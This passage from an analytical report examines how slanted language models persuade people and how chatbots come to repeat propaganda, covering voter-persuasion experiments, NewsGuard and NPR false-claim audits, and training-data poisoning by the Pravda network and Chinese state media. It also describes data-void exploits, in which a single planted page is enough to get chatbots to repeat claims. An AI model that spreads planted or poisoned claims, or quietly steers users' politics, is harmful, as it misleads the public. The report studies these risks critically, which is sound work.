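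The experiment with the conspiracy-trained model also came closest to testing an ideologically tuned open model on people. Average opinion shifted by 0.10 on the study's scale among people who read the model's text and by 0.06 among those who read neutral text. The researchers did not test whether that difference was statistically significant. They also did not compare the model with the original version, so the study can't show whether the conspiracy training made it more persuasive.

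### Conversations with slanted models

In two other experiments, people talked to politically biased models that the researchers had not tuned to take a side. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, made liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 by adding hidden instructions to each prompt. They chose this over fine-tuning because it needed no training data. Their 299 participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, discussed obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. They also divided a city's budget with the model's advice.

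Opinions and budgets generally moved towards the model's side, even among people from the other party. Democrats who talked with the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. About half of the people who used a biased model noticed the bias, but noticing it did not detectably change the model's influence on them. The biased models used much the same persuasive techniques as a neutral one but differed in what they emphasized, such as safety or fairness.

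Conditions favoured influence because few people hold firm views on covenant marriage, and most participants began by asking the model to explain the topic, as they might ask a search engine. The experiment shows that a slanted source can shape opinions on unfamiliar subjects, and that a prompt is enough to produce the slant. It cannot show whether a tuned model would be more persuasive.

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had registered American voters discuss Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, without giving the models partisan instructions. All three models favoured Biden, a lean that came from their developers' training. In tests on three open models, the versions trained to follow instructions leaned further towards Biden than the base versions.

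The experiment had 935 participants, of whom 240 formed a control group that wrote down their political thoughts instead of talking with a model. After five exchanges, Biden's lead among those who had talked with a model grew from 0.7 to 4.6 per cent. Compared with the control group, the conversations raised support for Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

A stronger slant was not always more persuasive. Llama 3 favoured Biden most and had the largest effect on undecided voters, but it hardly moved Trump supporters, some of whom complained about its bias. GPT-4 had the mildest slant and moved Trump supporters about four times as far as Llama 3 did. Potter and colleagues could not establish which features of the conversations changed people's minds, but if the pattern holds, a model tuned to be openly partisan might be better at encouraging its own side than at winning over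 opponents.

### From a paid survey to an electorate

Nearly all these participants were paid to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would hold long, fact-filled political conversations with a chatbot outside a survey. The effect also faded, with 36 to 42 per cent of it remaining one month after participants in the UK experiments talked with GPT-4o.

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of these obstacles. In two experiments with about 10,400 Americans, conversations with Claude were roughly as persuasive as campaign videos and advertisements. The first was about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The chatbot and a video each raised support by about 13 points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

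The cost per persuaded voter is *c*/(*e* × *r*), where *c* is the cost of reaching one person, *e* is the effect in the survey, and *r* is the share of that effect that remains outside the survey. Chen and colleagues used the lasting effect of 5 points for *e*. They priced YouTube advertisements at $50 per 1,000 views. They recruited people to chat through Prolific and through advertisements on Meta's platforms, with and without a $1 reward.

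| Method | Cost per person reached | Share of survey effect assumed | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 1% | $100 |
| Chat via Meta, no reward | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |
| Chat via Meta, $1 reward | $2.64 | 100% | $53 |
| Chat via Prolific | $2.39 | 100% | $48 |

The chatbot's apparent advantage depends on the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's survey effect would survive in real life, and used the lowest answer, 1 per cent. The median answer was 14 per cent, which would bring the advertisement down to about $7 per persuaded voter. They assumed that the chatbot's full survey effect would survive, which they acknowledge may be too generous. At 14 per cent, the chatbot would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changed their answer about college fees, which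 may not change how they vote.

Chatbots are also hard to scale up. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with the reward, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade an estimated 5,500.

On these figures, an open model's low running costs would hardly matter to a propagandist who wanted conversations, because generating the chatbot's side cost only about 5 cents of the $3.68. The rest went on finding someone willing to talk. A more persuasive model would save more. If a reward model raised the lasting effect by half, as it did the immediate effect of the small Llama model, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $74 to about $49. The savings would cover the $135,000 spent on training conversations after about 5,500 people had changed their minds, as many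 as Chen and colleagues expected to persuade among all of Prolific's American members.

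## What audits of chatbots repeating propaganda measure

Chen and colleagues estimated that most of the cost of persuading people by chatbot came from finding people willing to talk to it. Mainstream chatbots already have an audience, and Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that about 10 per cent of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes. A propagandist who got claims into those chatbots' answers would not have to recruit anyone. A partisan model could be used to write the web pages that mainstream chatbots read, or it could be the chatbot that people ask.

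Most of the evidence comes from false-claim audits, in which researchers prompt chatbots with known falsehoods and count how often the chatbots repeat, debunk or decline to discuss them.

### Thirty answers per chatbot

The best-known audits are by NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sources. For its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims spreading online and write three prompts about each, so each chatbot gives 30 answers. The neutral prompt asks for the facts. The leading prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for more details. The malicious prompt tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. An answer that repeats the claim counts as misinformation even if it also urges caution.

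NewsGuard usually publishes only averages, but it named the chatbots in its August 2025 results. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude repeated false claims 10 per cent of the time and Gemini 16.67 per cent. Those rates correspond to three answers out of 30 for Claude and five out of 30 for Gemini. The 95 per cent intervals run from roughly 3 to 26 per cent for Claude and from 7 to 34 per cent for Gemini, so the audit can't establish which was more reliable. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the 30 answers were independent. A chatbot that gets a claim wrong on one prompt is more likely to get it wrong on the other two.

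An audit of this size can still detect very large differences. When NewsGuard launched the monitor in 2024, the worst chatbot repeated false claims 70 per cent of the time and the best 6.67 per cent, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*.

### The rise from 18 to 35 per cent

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of chatbot responses repeating a false claim rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent in August 2025, while refusals fell from 31 per cent of responses to zero. NewsGuard attributes this to chatbots gaining web search, starting to answer questions about recent news and treating unreliable sites as credible.

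| Audit | Repeated | Declined | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Debunks also became more common over that year, rising from 51 to 65 per cent. Among answers that took a position, the false share rose from 26 to 35 per cent, well short of doubling. NewsGuard acknowledged in its September 2025 press release that its broader fail rate, which counts both refusals and false answers, fell from 49 to 35 per cent.

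The launch audit had found 30 per cent, so the starting point was also unusually low. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) found 20 per cent, a month before the 35 per cent result. Chatbots are unlikely to have become that much worse in a month, so the new set of ten claims probably explains much of the jump. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributed June's high rate to breaking news such as the Israel–Iran war.

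NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the rate was more than 28 per cent across 11 chatbots in January 2026. NewsGuard's public summary of its May 2026 audit gives no overall rate. The published figures vary too much between audits to establish a trend.

### The NPR test

The American public broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on a different test, published in August 2026. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* used 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, with a neutral and a leading question about each. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six pointed out the error.

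Overall, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse the claim or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. NPR called an answer muddled if it met only some of these conditions and a complete failure if it met none.

NPR also ran the questions through four search engines. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard is lenient because a user might click on a bad link even when a good one was available. Even so, chatbots left a claim entirely unchallenged less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries at the top of search results left claims unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did.

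Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use. The first objection is partly fair for muddled answers, but one from Meta AI shows why NPR didn't accept them as debunks. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and gave no caution until the sixth paragraph.

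Google's second objection is stronger. These audits estimate how often a chatbot fails when asked about a known falsehood, but they can't show how often people ask about one. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) automatically generated questions from documented propaganda and news items and put them to five models. They found much less propaganda than earlier small tests had suggested, especially when the questions resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine.

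### Why the results differ

About a quarter of the answers in NPR's test did not debunk the false claim, and about 28 per cent of those in NewsGuard's January audit repeated one. NPR presented its result as surprisingly good, while NewsGuard presents its own as alarming. The similarity between the figures may be partly a coincidence, because the tests differed in several ways.

Unlike NPR, NewsGuard used malicious prompts. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends them on the grounds that real propagandists use chatbots this way, which is true. But NewsGuard's average combines the risk that a chatbot will help propagandists by writing false articles on request with the risk that it will mislead ordinary users by answering neutral questions falsely. Only the second risk is relevant to how claims reach the public through chatbots.

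The claims also differed in age. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, when few debunks exist. Some of the narratives in the NPR test were seven months old, which gave fact-checkers more time to respond.

Definitions matter even more in other audits. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a study in which 90 per cent of chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, found that chatbots cite propaganda in most answers about international conflicts. However, a chatbot can cite a propaganda outlet while rejecting its claims.

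NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in results that make chatbots look unreliable. It sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, as well as data for building safeguards into AI models. NPR's test is a partial check on this. NPR coded the answers itself, but it relied on claims and fact-checks that NewsGuard supplied. Morgan Wack, who led the DC Weekly study, has audited some of the same chatbots with similar claims and found similar failure rates.

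### Partisan sites in election answers

In September 2026 NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in *Politico Magazine* that comes closer to testing domestic partisan propaganda. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives the details. The analysts asked seven chatbots about elections, using prompts that involved 12 partisan sites posing as local news, six on each side. Of the 168 answers, 48.2 per cent cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7 per cent of all answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the answer itself.

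Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 per cent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 per cent. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more often, so the gap may not reflect political bias in the chatbots. If frequent publishing increases citations, a model that makes articles cheaper to produce could help a network get cited, but the audit did not test this or establish who or what wrote the articles.

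The 48.2 per cent figure is not a rate of false claims. A partisan site can report accurately while choosing only facts that favour its side. A chatbot that cites the site without naming its owners presents that selection as ordinary local news. The figure also does not apply to election questions in general, because the analysts built the prompts around these sites.

### Two routes into an answer

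Propaganda can enter a chatbot's answer through web search, when the chatbot bases its answer on some of the pages a search engine returns. A page can affect answers as soon as the search engine lists it, and the provider can stop this by blocking the site. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) describes a NewsGuard audit that tested chatbots on stories from the fake local news sites of John Mark Dougan, whom Recorded Future links to CopyCop. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers, sometimes citing the sites as authorities.

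The other route is training data. If a developer trains a model on text that contains propaganda, the model may reproduce it without searching for anything, so blocking the site afterwards doesn't help.

Researchers suspect the Pravda network of using both routes. The network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024, spreading just 207 false claims. Few people read the sites, and the American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded that they were probably meant for chatbots, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming".

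*Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site. A year later it held about 40,000, still a tiny part of an archive that adds roughly two billion items a month.

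An article's presence in the archive doesn't prove that any model learned from it, because developers filter the data before training. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and seeing whether it could continue the text. Meta had finished collecting that model's training data in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab used older propaganda. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. It could not reproduce material from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. A model that can reproduce an article from its first sentence also may not present the article's claims as true when a user asks about them.

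The evidence that training data changes answers is stronger for Chinese state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026) that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents in a public training collection matched state-coordinated media, rising to as high as 24 per cent among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

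They then further trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on such material. After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80 per cent of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The propaganda had in effect made the model partisan, but they measured how favourable its answers were, not whether it repeated specific false claims.

### Manipulation or missing sources

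In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, using obscure questions, and not separating claims chatbots repeated from claims they flagged as disinformation. They ran their own test in April with four chatbots and 13 prompts. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three covered widely debunked claims, and five matched narrow details in Pravda stories that mainstream media had not covered.

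Of 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim (5 per cent) and 34 cited a Pravda site (8 per cent). All 34 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts or the narrow prompts. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had corrupted chatbots in general, its sites should also have appeared in answers about well-known claims. They think the chatbots instead used whatever was available on topics about which reliable sources have published little, known as data voids.

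Thirteen prompts are too few to be conclusive, and chatbots may have improved in the weeks after NewsGuard's report. NewsGuard says replications get different results because new debunks appear online and chatbots begin to cite them. But this argument fits the data-void explanation well, since it implies that chatbots go wrong when there is nothing better to cite. A working paper by Wack, described by NPR, also found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

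A propagandist can also find or create a data void. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, set up 56 data voids and published a single page in each. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics. The planted page or its content appeared in 31 per cent of answers, and in 42.3 per cent when the page was on an established site or one the researchers had submitted to search engines. Only 26.8 per cent of the answers that used or cited the content carried a warning.

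One page was often enough to get a chatbot to repeat a claim, so a model that can write thousands of pages would add little in a true data void. The propagandist would gain more from a site that search engines index, and would also need people to ask the right question. Guerra and colleagues assumed that something had already prompted users to look up the topic, such as a post in a parents' forum, but did not test that step. Volume may matter more on subjects where the chatbot can also find reliable pages.

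A lack of published sources can't explain every failure. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots gave misinformation about fake content and false claims both before and after the charity published articles on them.

### Models with a slant of their own

The audits of ChatGPT, Gemini and similar products are relevant to a partisan model that writes web pages, but much less relevant to one that people question directly. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested new conservative chatbots with political quizzes, as Rozado had done with his models. A quiz can reveal a chatbot's leaning but not whether it repeats its side's false claims. A partisan model might repeat such claims more often, or it might just emphasize different facts. Emphasizing different facts could suit a propagandist equally well, since invented claims did not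 make Llama more persuasive.

NewsGuard came closer in an audit of five Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, both of which have downloadable versions. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that the models repeated or failed to correct pro-Chinese false claims 60 per cent of the time. The figure isn't comparable with the 35 per cent from August 2025, because all ten claims came from Chinese state-affiliated media. The models' original developers introduced the slant, so the audit can't show what a few hundred dollars of tuning would do.

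Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared Gemma 3, an open model from Google, with three versions that other developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian speakers. The questions covered ten disputed narratives about Ukraine, such as whether the 2014 Euromaidan protests were an American-organized coup. The researchers asked each model to divide 100 per cent between the factual position and the Kremlin's. The table gives the average share for the factual position when they asked for a detailed analysis in Russian.

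| Model | Adapted for | Factual position |
|---|---|---|
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |
| Gemma 3 | Not adapted | 70% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |

Lapa, a Ukrainian model, was the least resistant to the Kremlin's narratives, and Saiga, the Russian model, was the most resistant. On the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, Lapa gave the factual position 30 per cent and Saiga gave it 95 per cent. Both listed much the same facts, but Saiga labelled the Kremlin's arguments propaganda, while Lapa presented them as legitimate counter-arguments.

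Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's training text was mostly literary and everyday Ukrainian, while Saiga's probably included Russian-language journalism that rebuts these narratives. They did not check this against the training data. Lapa did worst in Russian, a language it may have handled poorly. Language also affects mainstream chatbots. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) reported failure rates above 50 per cent in Russian and Chinese, counting refusals as failures.

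The results also depended on how the question was asked. In Russian, MamayLM was well above the four-model average when asked for a detailed analysis but slightly below it when asked for a quick answer. The study covers only one base model and ten narratives, and people rarely ask chatbots for percentages.

These developers were adapting Gemma to a language and its culture, and the slant was apparently a side effect. Rozado and the Brown team chose training examples for their political slant, and their models leaned the same way. That makes deliberate tuning more predictable, at least on political quizzes. But a model tuned on conservative answers about taxes wouldn't necessarily repeat a conservative falsehood about a stolen election. Testing that would require a false-claim audit that gives the tuned model and the original the same prompts.
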